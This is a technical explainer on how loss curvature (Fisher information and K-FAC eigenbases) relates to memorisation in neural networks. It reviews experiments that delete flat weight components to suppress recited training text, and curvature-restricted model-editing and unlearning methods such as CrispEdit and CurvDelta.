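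If the eigenvectors are the separate inputs and outputs, EK-FAC recovers the true curvatures. If they are instead (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, EK-FAC gives all four components a curvature of ¼, which hides both the mechanisms and the flat directions. It is therefore important to check for gaps in the eigenvalues of A and G separately, not just in their products.

K-FAC also treats each layer separately, so it misses flat directions that combine changes in different layers, such as the one in the two-weight network.

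Finally, a layer may represent more features (properties of the data that correspond to directions in its input) than it has input dimensions. The layer's pq components use only q different input directions, so some features can't have an eigenvector of their own. For example, a two-dimensional input might have three features, represented by unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other, with exactly one active at a time. If all three are equally common, A has two equal eigenvalues, so any two orthogonal directions can serve as its eigenvectors, but at most one feature can match an eigenvector.

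Making the first feature twice as common as each of the others removes the ambiguity but doesn't solve the problem. The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0.625, points along the common feature, and the second, with eigenvalue 0.375, points along the difference between the two rarer ones. The inputs with the largest positive components along the second eigenvector would contain one of the rarer features, and those with the largest negative components would contain the other.

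## What a layer loses when its flat components are removed

Researchers can use the curvature basis to delete a layer's flattest components and test what the network can no longer do. In the networks tested this way, much of what disappears is memorised training data. This seems to contradict earlier work, which found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples.

### Sharp on one example, flat on average

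Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, deliberately overfitted image classifiers and measured how sharply the loss curved around each training image. They compared this with an existing memorisation score, which measures how much the prediction for an image changes when networks train without it. The two scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. They also mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10 and found that a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time.

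*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. When models were starting to memorise, the training images they copied had higher curvature than the ones they didn't. However, curvature could not show how often a model copied a particular image.

Averaging over many inputs resolves the contradiction. Suppose a network is run on 100 inputs and uses one weight direction for all of them and another for a single memorised input.

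| | Shared direction | Direction for one memorised input |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that depend on it | 100 | 1 |
| Curvature on each of those inputs | 1 | 50 |
| Average curvature over all inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in loss after a step of length 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Largest rise on any one input | 0.5 | 25 |

The second direction is 50 times as steep as the first on the memorised input that depends on it, but only half as steep on average. Removing the second direction therefore does little damage overall but ruins performance on that input.

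The Fisher information averages curvature over all inputs, so a direction that is sharp for only one example is diluted by the number of inputs. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel in the average, but they can't cancel, because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher information. In a sample of 20 million tokens, a direction that serves one 48-token passage would need more than 400,000 times as much curvature on those tokens as a shared direction has on ordinary ones to reach the same average.

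This explanation assumes that the loss on memorised examples is sharply curved with respect to the weights. Garg and colleagues and *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* instead measure curvature with respect to the input image, which is related but not the same. If a network's loss on an input x is ℓ(wx), where w is a single weight, the curvature is w²ℓ″ with respect to the input and x²ℓ″ with respect to the weight. A large ℓ″ raises both, but when x is small, the loss can be sharply curved with respect to the input and flat with respect to the weight.

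Confidence also makes memorised text look flat, because the Fisher information is small wherever a model is nearly certain of its prediction. A passage the model recites confidently therefore adds little curvature, even when the sample includes it. By the end of training, a memorised passage may have little curvature even when measured alone. Garg and colleagues averaged their curvature measurements over all of training, and found this crucial for matching the memorisation scores.

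### Removing flat components from a language model

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public, which makes it possible to check what the model has memorised. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of that text. Each of the model's 32 MLP layers has two matrices, the up and gate projections, that are applied to the layer's input. In layers 23, 24 and 25, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components of these matrices, enough to account for 60% of the curvature mass, and set the rest to zero. They did no further training.

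The recitation data consisted of 1,000 passages from the training text for which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. Half were used to choose the settings and half for testing. A second test used 512 famous quotations, with the model supplying the last eight tokens of each.

They compared the edit with two alternatives. The first, BalancedSubnet, is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a list of memorised passages but stays low on ordinary text. The second removes the smallest singular components of a layer's weight matrices and uses no data to find them.

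| Model and edit | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion weights** | | | |
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Flat components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| **1 billion weights** | | | |
| No edit | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
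| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Flat components removed | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| Small singular components removed | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

All three methods nearly eliminated exact recitation of the passages. BalancedSubnet did much worse on the quotations, which were not on its list. When the 7-billion-weight model edited with BalancedSubnet did detect a memorised passage, it usually repeated the word "measure" over and over. With its flat components removed instead, the model continued with plausible text that differed from the original.

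Some memorised text survived the edit. The model could still continue the preamble to the United States Constitution, perhaps because so many documents quote it that the weight directions it relies on are not especially flat. The model also continued the opening line of the first Harry Potter book correctly, except that it placed Privet Drive in London. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased the memories, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

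### How much of the effect comes from curvature

Exact recitation is easily disrupted, because one wrong token in 48 counts as failure. If each token independently had a 93% chance of surviving an edit, only 3% of the passages would survive intact, so part of the fall to 3.4% could come from modest damage to every token. At the same rate, 56% of the eight-token quotation endings would survive, but only 16.1% did, so such damage can't fully explain the result for the quotations. Removing random components until perplexity rose by the same amount would show how much recitation is lost from any damage of this size.

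Singular values did almost as well as curvature on the larger model, trailing by 1.4 percentage points on the quotations. That is about seven quotations out of 512, which could easily be chance. On the smaller model, curvature led by 12 points. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the matrices' largest singular components may happen to line up with directions of high curvature. The two edits were also applied in different places. For the 7-billion-weight model, the best singular-value edit changed only layer 21, where it removed half the components of the gate projection.

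Finding the flat components requires only unlabelled text, but choosing the layers required labels. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on passages they already knew the model had memorised. The quotations are the fairer test because this search didn't use them. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, by omrifahn, gives instructions for a reproduction on a 1-billion-weight model but reports no results. omrifahn had to guess the layers because the original paper doesn't list them for that size.

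Another method gives some independent support for editing late layers. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses memorised text in an earlier 7-billion-weight OLMo model by changing the vectors that MLP neurons write. The simplest version of the method made 83.7% of its changes in the last eight of 32 layers, but a competing method made only 47.8% there, so the location depends partly on the technique.

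*Interpreting Complexity*, a forum post about a different approach to measuring complexity, objects that Hessian accounts of memorisation depend on how a model's weights are parameterised. The objection applies to this edit because scaling up a row of OLMo-2's up projection and scaling down the matching column of the output matrix changes the row's curvature but not the model's behaviour, as with the rescalings described earlier. The edit could therefore delete the row's components from one version of the model and keep them in another that behaves identically.

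### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Training a network on some wrong labels lets researchers test whether it still encodes the correct label for an image after memorising the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in ImageNet and trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on the dataset. They then removed flat components from its first and last MLP layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

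| | No edit | Flat components removed | Small singular components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The edited network gave the true label for two-thirds of the images whose wrong labels it had memorised, and it classified new images better than before. This is stronger evidence than the language model results, because general damage to the network would not correct its wrong answers. The same architecture trained without wrong labels reached 77.2% accuracy on new images, so the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

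Merullo and colleagues also trained versions of the network with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger weight decay usually made memorised and ordinary images differ more in how strongly they activated the steep and flat components.

### Separation in some layers and not in others

K-FAC is an approximation, so the components it identifies as flat may not be flat. Bernstein and colleagues removed this uncertainty by computing each layer's exact Fisher information in ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They kept the top k eigenvectors of one layer at a time and left the other layers unchanged.

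The first experiment used a training set of 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network could learn the random labels only by memorising them, and it reached 100% accuracy on the whole training set. With about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, it classified photographs almost as well as before but got less than 30% of the noise images right. Accuracy on training and test photographs rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so the steep directions also helped the network classify photographs it had not seen.

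In the last layer, however, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together, and about the top 5% of eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on both. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of the two kinds of image have merged by this point. If earlier layers have already turned a memorised noise image labelled "cat" into something that resembles a cat, the last layer can handle it with the same weights it uses for real cats.

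This doesn't conflict with the successful edit to the last MLP layer of the vision transformer, because that layer comes before the final classifier.

### The eigenvectors depend on the data

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. They computed the Fisher information once on correctly labelled images only and once on a sample of the full training set. The Fisher information doesn't use the dataset's labels, so the two versions differ only in which images they include.

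In the first layer, both versions partly separated the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones. In a convolutional layer near the end of the network, the choice of images mattered a great deal. With the clean version, accuracy on new images peaked before the network had recovered all its memorised wrong labels, and the network gave many of the mislabelled images their true labels. With the full version, the separation was much weaker. Editing all layers at once separated the two kinds of image only with the clean version.

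In the earlier example, suppose ten of the 100 inputs are mislabelled and all depend on the same extra direction, which has a curvature of 50 on each. Its average curvature is then 5, higher than the shared direction's. Without those ten inputs, its average falls to zero, while the shared direction's stays at 1. A direction used by a rare memory is flat on average, but one used by several memories can be steep if the sample contains enough of them.

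Leaving out exactly the mislabelled images requires some knowledge of the labels. It may be simpler to compute the Fisher information on inputs outside the training set, which the network can't have memorised. For a language model, this could be text published after its training ended.

### How many examples use a component

If flat components are flat because few examples use them, we should be able to count those examples. Bernstein and colleagues do this with a participation ratio. Let cᵢ be the curvature that example i alone gives to an eigenvector. Over n examples, the ratio is

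(Σcᵢ)² / (nΣcᵢ²).

In the first example above, the shared direction has a ratio of 100²/(100 × 100) = 1, and the direction for the memorised input has a ratio of 50²/(100 × 50²) = 0.01. The ratio is therefore roughly the fraction of examples that contribute, whatever the average curvature is.

In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the steepest eigenvectors to the flattest. Photographs dominated the steep end and noise images dominated the flat end, as expected from the averaging argument. But in the network trained with wrong labels, correct and mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion across the whole spectrum.

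A mislabelled photograph still contains ordinary edges and colours, so the first layer probably processes it much as it does any other photograph. The constant proportion also fits the finding that including mislabelled images made little difference in this layer. A layer's flat components can therefore help a network memorise wrong labels without being used mainly for the mislabelled images.

Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization* compares the internal representations of networks trained on random and on structured labels. Both sets of representations had large second-order variation, but it was concentrated in a few sharp spikes with random labels and spread smoothly and widely with structured labels. Here too, the total amount of curvature was less informative than its distribution.

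Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether a memorised example depends on the weight directions that are steep for it alone. They computed the Fisher information of a single image and removed the weights' components along its top eigenvectors. With ten classes, at most nine directions have nonzero curvature for one image, so removing nine is enough to eliminate them all. After the removal, networks lost the trained labels of noise images more often than those of photographs, and of mislabelled images more often than correctly labelled ones. They gave mislabelled images the true label more often than the false one they had been trained on.

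Removing the directions for one memorised image can also damage the layer's memory of others. Removing nine directions for a mislabelled image left accuracy on all the mislabelled images at 99.8%. Doing the same for a noise image cut accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on training photographs stayed at 100%. This suggests that the noise images shared many of the directions used to memorise them, rather than each having its own.

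### Memorised tasks in a small transformer

A network can also memorise tasks that it never sees directly. Bernstein and colleagues trained small three-block transformers on sequences of pairs (x, y), where x was a list of five numbers and y was a weighted sum of them. The weights stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from the earlier pairs. This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input.

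When the training data contained only a small set of different weightings, the model first learned to handle new ones, then got worse at them as it memorised the set. Removing flat components from the MLP in the second block partly reversed this. The model got worse at the memorised weightings and recovered about half of the ability it had lost on new ones since its best point in training.

Only that MLP behaved this way. In the other two MLPs and all three attention layers, removing flat components made the model worse at both kinds of task. Flat components held memorised tasks in that one MLP and useful computation in the other layers, so an investigator could not have used low curvature alone to choose which ones to remove.

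### When useful features go with the noise

Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to work out when this kind of removal helps. Each example has r informative features, which determine the correct answer, and d random features, which are unrelated to it and differ between examples, like a barcode. Some of the training answers have the wrong sign.

In a finite training set, the barcodes happen to correlate slightly with the errors. Ordinary least squares takes advantage of this and gives the barcode features nonzero weights, which help to reproduce the wrong answers and add noise on new data. If n is the number of training examples and σ² is the total variance of the noise in the answers, setting the barcode weights to zero after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

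σ²d/(n − r − d − 1).

The formula holds when n − r is greater than d + 1. With 10 informative and 100 random features, the improvement is 0.11σ² for 1,000 training examples and 0.53σ² for 300. With less data, the model relies more on the random features, so removing them helps more.

An investigator who looks only at curvature doesn't know which features are barcodes. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature matrix is the covariance of the inputs, so a feature's curvature is its variance. The barcode features have a variance of 1. An informative feature separates from them in the spectrum only if its own variance exceeds

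1 + √(d/(n − r)).

This threshold is 1.32 with 1,000 examples and 1.59 with 300. An informative feature with a variance of 1.4 would therefore stand out with 1,000 examples. With 300, its eigenvector would mix with the barcodes, so removing the flat components would also remove part of the feature.

The model predicts best with all its components when few answers are wrong. When many are wrong, it predicts best with an intermediate number of components, because removing the rest reduces noise enough to outweigh the loss of some useful information.

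### Arithmetic and rare facts

The language model that Merullo and colleagues edited lost useful abilities too. The table gives accuracies for the 7-billion-weight model.

| Task | No edit | Flat components removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Yes/no questions about a supplied passage | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
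| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, factual questions from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

In the main comparison, the model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source supplied. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics.

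The apparent improvements in logic are less certain than the losses. The largest gain in a set of 27 reasoning tasks was on true/false expressions, and it amounts to 12 questions out of 250. Five of the tasks improved, four stayed the same and 18 got worse. The score for counting objects, one of the 27 tasks, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%.

BalancedSubnet nearly eliminated recitation of the listed passages while keeping most of the model's arithmetic and factual knowledge, so suppressing those passages doesn't require giving up these abilities. Removing flat components harmed them because it also removes whatever else depends on those components. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and says it can be heavy-handed.

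The edited model's mathematical mistakes were often narrow. In one problem, it reasoned exactly as before, correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a set of university-level mathematics questions fell by a third, but accuracy on the matching computer science questions hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues could partly predict these differences from the unedited model. In the layers to be edited, memorised text activated the flat components about 1.6 times as strongly as questions with supporting information did. Two-digit addition and subtraction problems activated them more strongly than ordinary text did.

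Removing the flat components reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on relations that are common in text, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. On the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, but the pattern matches the prediction from the averaging argument.

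*The Truth is in There* (2023), by contrast, reports that removing small singular components from selected layers of language models enabled the models to answer some factual questions they had previously got wrong. These questions were mostly about facts that appeared rarely in the training data. With the full weight matrix, the model often predicted a generic word, and with the small components alone, it sometimes gave a wrong answer of the right type. Small components can therefore interfere with recalling a rare fact as well as store one. The two teams also ranked components differently and chose layers for different purposes, one to suppress recitation and the other to improve answers.

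Many flat components thus seem to be narrowly used, but narrow use is not always memorisation. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic might depend on a precise and sophisticated mechanism whose directions are flat only because ordinary text seldom needs it. Their two-digit problems can't distinguish such a mechanism from memorisation, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a model could have memorised many of the sums. Longer numbers would rule out most memorised answers, but an investigator would then have to score each digit separately, because a small drop in accuracy on each digit would otherwise look like the loss of the whole skill.

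## Editing a model within its flat directions

If a network doesn't need its flat directions, we should be able to write new content into them without harming its existing abilities. Researchers have tried this by teaching language models new facts and skills while changing the weights only along directions that look flat on a sample of text. The models kept most of the abilities the researchers measured, but this doesn't show that the flat directions were unused.

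### How CrispEdit restricts an update

*CrispEdit* (Ikram et al.) trains a model on new answers while limiting how much its predictions change on a separate preservation dataset. It measures this change with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation in the model's outputs. For cross-entropy, this divergence is the KL version of the behavioural loss, so its curvature is the Fisher information.

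The method has four steps:

1. Run the preservation data through the model and compute the K-FAC factors A and G for each layer to be edited.
2. Multiply their eigenvalues to get the curvature of every component in the curvature basis. Block the steepest components, up to a chosen share γ of the curvature mass. The mask M has a 0 for each blocked component and a 1 for each of the others.
3. Compute the gradient Q of the loss on the new answers, and remove its blocked components: Q′ = U_G((U_GᵀQU_A) ∘ M)U_Aᵀ, where ∘ multiplies matching entries.
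4. Update the weights with Q′ and repeat from step 3.

In the earlier K-FAC example with two inputs and two outputs, setting γ to 0.8 blocks the two components that make up the first row of W. *CrispEdit* keeps the second row and trains it further, whereas deleting the flat components would set that row to zero. *CrispEdit* also aims to prevent any movement along steep directions, which elastic weight consolidation only penalises.

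A sequential version handles edits that arrive in batches. After each batch, it adds the new examples to the running averages A and G, so that later edits also avoid the directions that earlier edits depend on.

### Editors that use only a layer's inputs

Earlier editors such as AlphaEdit and Adam-NSCL look for changes ΔW that leave a layer's outputs the same on the preservation data, so that ΔWa = 0 for every input a. These changes form the null space of the inputs. Ikram and colleagues call this approach a strict special case of their method. They prove that the null space lies within the flat space, but it is strictly smaller only if later layers are insensitive to some changes in the layer's outputs.

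The relationship can fail in practice because real editors use approximate null spaces. Suppose A has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, with eigenvectors v₁ and v₂, and G has eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, with eigenvectors u₁ and u₂. An input-only editor treats v₂ as negligible, while *CrispEdit* might allow any component with curvature below 0.5.

| Component | Curvature | Input-only editor | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
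| u₁v₁ᵀ | 100 | Blocked | Blocked |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 1 | Allowed | Blocked |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 0.1 | Blocked | Allowed |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.001 | Allowed | Allowed |

Each method allows some components that the other does not. If the second eigenvalue of A were exactly zero, u₁v₂ᵀ would have no curvature and *CrispEdit* would allow it too.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, identify another limit on what G can contribute. Some editors first decide how the layer's output should change for each new fact, then solve for the smallest suitable ΔW. Let the columns of K be the layer's inputs for the new facts and the columns of R the required output changes. Minimising the K-FAC cost subject to ΔWK = R gives

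ΔW = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹.

G drops out because the output changes were already fixed. Output curvature can help only if the editing method can choose among different output changes, as *CrispEdit* can.

### How well the edits worked

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. They estimated curvature from 10,000 Wikipedia samples and changed one MLP matrix in each of five layers. The table gives results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The edited model answered these both with a prompt asking for an answer and with the question alone, and another language model judged its answers.

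| Method | New answer given, with prompt | New answer given, question alone | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 1.9% | 69.2% | 29.6% | 39.5% |
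| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

Across ZsRE and two other sets of edits, *CrispEdit* lowered the average score on five ability benchmarks by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. The researchers used 200 examples per task, so a single score near 70% has a standard error of about three points. The edits were less reliable than the first column suggests, since on the other two datasets the model gave the new answer to only 38% and 28% of questions asked without the prompt.

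In this table, both input-only methods damaged mathematical ability far more than *CrispEdit* did. The null-space argument doesn't explain this, since a more restrictive editor should learn less but preserve more. Ikram and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit could learn the edits only with a threshold so loose that its null space became a poor approximation. Fine-tuning one layer preserved the measured abilities just as well as *CrispEdit* without using curvature, but fewer edits succeeded. Its success rate with the prompt fell to 53.5% for 10,000 edits, compared with 77.4% for *CrispEdit*.

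The damage was greater in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. After 3,000 edits, its average on the five benchmarks fell by 4 to 7 points, depending on the dataset. On ZsRE, its instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%.

The larger model also lost accuracy on facts that the edits should have left alone. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, its score on these unedited facts fell from 89.4% to 55.2% when the test supplied the preceding words of each correct answer. AlphaEdit kept this score at 69.1%. An edited model can therefore do well on broad benchmarks even when the edits have damaged knowledge closer to them.

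*CrispEdit* used some directions that were not close to flat. Its ZsRE results use a γ of 0.7, which allows edits to change components with 30% of the curvature mass. Raising γ to 0.99 cut the success rate from 80.5% to 37.8% without clearly improving the benchmark results. On CounterFact, lowering γ to 0.5 reduced the mathematics score to 43.5%, so the safe threshold depends on the edits.

With γ at 0.9, 100 preservation samples were enough to keep the mathematics score at 75% on ZsRE. Wikipedia contains few school mathematics problems, so the restriction may have preserved something more general. In examples printed by Ikram and colleagues, models fine-tuned without the restriction repeated the new answer over and over. *CrispEdit* may have preserved some of the mathematics score simply by keeping the model able to write a normal answer.

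### CurvDelta's stricter rule

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, allow a component only if both of its eigenvectors are among the flatter ones for their factor. In the two-by-two table above, this leaves only u₂v₂ᵀ. The rule discards some flat components, such as u₂v₁ᵀ, but it lets them write the allowed change as

ΔW = P_G δ P_A,

where δ is a trainable matrix and P_G and P_A remove the steep output and input directions. This form takes less memory because the program stores only the steep eigenvectors.

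It also gives a simple bound on the predicted damage. If κ is the largest curvature among the allowed components, and c_ij are the coordinates of ΔW, then

½Σλ_iμ_jc_ij² ≤ ½κ‖ΔW‖²,

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. In the example, κ is 0.001, so a change of length 2 has a predicted cost of at most 0.002. For several layers, the bounds add up.

Xiao and colleagues also correct a problem with projecting gradients, the method *CrispEdit* uses. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can turn a flat update into a steep one. In the two-weight network at (2, ½), the flat direction is (4, −1)/√17. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, −1) and changes the output to first order. *CurvDelta* instead projects the total weight change, which keeps it within the allowed space whatever the optimiser does.

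Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 mathematics or programming examples, using 256 passages of web text as preservation data. The table gives average scores on the new skill and on three tests of general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics | Knowledge after mathematics training | Programming | Knowledge after programming training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 45.6% | 15.9% | 45.6% |
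| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0% | 31.7% | 38.5% | 40.4% |
| Replay | 36.6% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 40.8% |
| CrispEdit | 36.0% | 36.9% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| CurvDelta | 34.7% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 44.4% |

*CurvDelta* had the best programming results on both measures. In mathematics, it did slightly worse on both than replay, which just mixes preservation text into the training data. But on a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, mathematics training with replay reduced the knowledge score from 24.2% to 14.4%, while training with *CurvDelta* reduced it to 22.9%.

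They also used *CurvDelta* for unlearning, training a model to lose particular knowledge. TOFU is a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to forget a tenth of the questions, the probability it gave to their answers fell from 99.2% to 6.5%, while its score for other knowledge and abilities stayed at about 63%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same objective reduced that score to 38.9%. On passages from real books, *CurvDelta* cut verbatim recall from 99.7% to 11.6%, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 69.1% to 55.8%. A model retrained without the unwanted text scored 68.6% on that knowledge.

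A control experiment on TOFU gives the best evidence that curvature itself helps. Xiao and colleagues compared editing within the flat space to editing within random and high-curvature spaces of the same dimension. At the highest learning rate, the model forgot less with either alternative and its other abilities suffered more. The benefit therefore didn't come only from restricting the edit to fewer directions.

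However, the bound on damage was far too low. The table compares the bound with the KL divergence measured on data the model was supposed to retain. The results are for a low-rank version of *CurvDelta*, in which δ is the product of two thin matrices.

| Learning rate | γ | Quadratic prediction | Bound | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.013 |
| 0.0002 | 0.7 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.038 |
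| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.074 |

Across nine settings, the measured divergence was about 2,400 to 1 million times the supposed upper bound. Higher derivatives, interactions between layers, errors in K-FAC and a difference in how the two calculations average over tokens could all contribute. The predictions still ranked the settings well, with a rank correlation of 0.95, so curvature was useful for choosing between settings but not for guaranteeing a limit on the damage.

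### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that a model can tolerate a particular change on the tests the researchers ran. The existing weights along the edited directions may still contribute to its output. In the earlier network whose output is u + v capped at 1, with both weights equal to 1, an edit could lower each weight by 0.4 without affecting the output, but deleting both weights would reduce the output to zero.

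Goodfire reported that deleting flat components damaged arithmetic and recall of rare facts, yet a model can keep its mathematical ability after edits within flat directions. Deletion removes whatever the components already contributed, while an edit adds to it, which helps explain the different results. The experiments also used different models, layers and thresholds, so they don't isolate the effect of deleting rather than editing.

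Abilities missing from the preservation data are not directly protected. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, estimating the input covariance A from two sources of text. The edited model scored 10.9% on school mathematics when they used Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they used text that the model had generated itself, starting from random tokens. Some directions that mathematics depended on had therefore looked free to change when A was estimated from Wikipedia.

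*CrispEdit* preserved mathematical ability using Wikipedia text as its preservation data, so an ability can survive editing even when that data doesn't represent it. But mathematical ability may have survived only because those particular edits didn't disturb it. A stronger test of whether directions are unused would be to make random changes of increasing size along them and measure abilities chosen independently of the preservation data.

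### Why later training can undo an edit

A direction that is flat for a model's old abilities can be steep for its new ones. This matters if training continues after the edit. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at ICML 2026, studies how further training on pretraining data reverses narrow fine-tuning. The experiments use Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and vary how much of the fine-tuning mix is fine-tuning data.

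Let g_P be the gradient of the pretraining loss, and g_F and H_F the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. A plain gradient step of size η on the pretraining data changes the fine-tuning loss by about

−η g_F·g_P + ½η² g_PᵀH_Fg_P.

The first term raises the loss if the two gradients point in conflicting directions. The second raises it whenever the fine-tuning loss curves upward along the step, even if the gradients are perpendicular.

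In Pythia-70M, the second-order term became more important as the proportion of fine-tuning data rose. The curvature along the steps that reversed the fine-tuning also rose steadily. This fits the observation that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the new behaviour more durable. The model is tiny by current standards, so the relative size of the two terms could differ in a large one.

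Splitting the change step by step can also understate the role of curvature. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is at a minimum, its curvature along the reversal direction is 5, and the weights take ten steps of length 0.1 in that direction. The loss rises by ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5. The second-order terms contribute only 0.025 per step, or 0.25 in total. The other 2.25 appears in the first-order terms, because curvature makes the gradient grow as the weights move away from the minimum. The gradient is zero before the first step, so a first-order estimate made there would be zero forgetting. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) also reports that a first-order model can be accurate locally but fail to predict forgetting over a whole fine-tuning run.

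*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models revert along a persistent direction set early in training. The two explanations are compatible, since early training could determine which way the weights move while the curvature of the fine-tuning loss determines how much of the new behaviour that movement destroys.

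## Measuring which weights different tasks share

An edit made for one task can damage another if both depend on the same weights. To look for shared weights, researchers run a network on data from each task, compute a Fisher information matrix for each, and compare the matrices. The network must be the same for every task so that matching entries refer to the same weight.

### The Fisher overlap

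Kirkpatrick and colleagues made this comparison to find out whether a network trained with elastic weight consolidation sets aside separate weights for each task. They divided each task's Fisher matrix by its trace, so that its diagonal adds up to one, and computed the distance

d² = ½ tr(F_A + F_B − 2(F_AF_B)^½).

The Fisher overlap is 1 − d². If both matrices are diagonal, with entries pᵢ and qᵢ, it simplifies to

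overlap = Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

The overlap is one if the tasks have the same relative scores and zero if no weight matters to both. For example, suppose three weights have scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for task A and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for task B. The overlap is √0.07 + √0.04 + √0.07 ≈ 0.73, which is surprisingly high for two tasks whose most important weights differ. Because of the square roots, a weight that matters a lot to one task and only a little to the other still adds a lot to the overlap.

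Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the measure to a digit classifier with six hidden layers. They created pairs of tasks by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each image. When the square was small (8 by 8 pixels), the two tasks depended on similar weights in every layer. When it covered most of the image (26 by 26 pixels), the overlap was smaller in the early layers, but the tasks still shared weights in the layers near the output. This makes sense because the tasks had very different inputs but the same ten classes.

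### Task2Vec

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, turned the Fisher diagonal into a general description of a task. Their method has four steps:

1. Take an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and freeze everything except its output layer.
2. Retrain the output layer on the new task.
3. Compute the Fisher diagonal for the frozen weights.
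4. Average the scores within each filter, a small group of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

This gives one number per filter, however many classes the task has. Direct Fisher estimates can be noisy on small datasets, so Achille and colleagues instead added random noise to the weights and learned how much noise each filter could tolerate.

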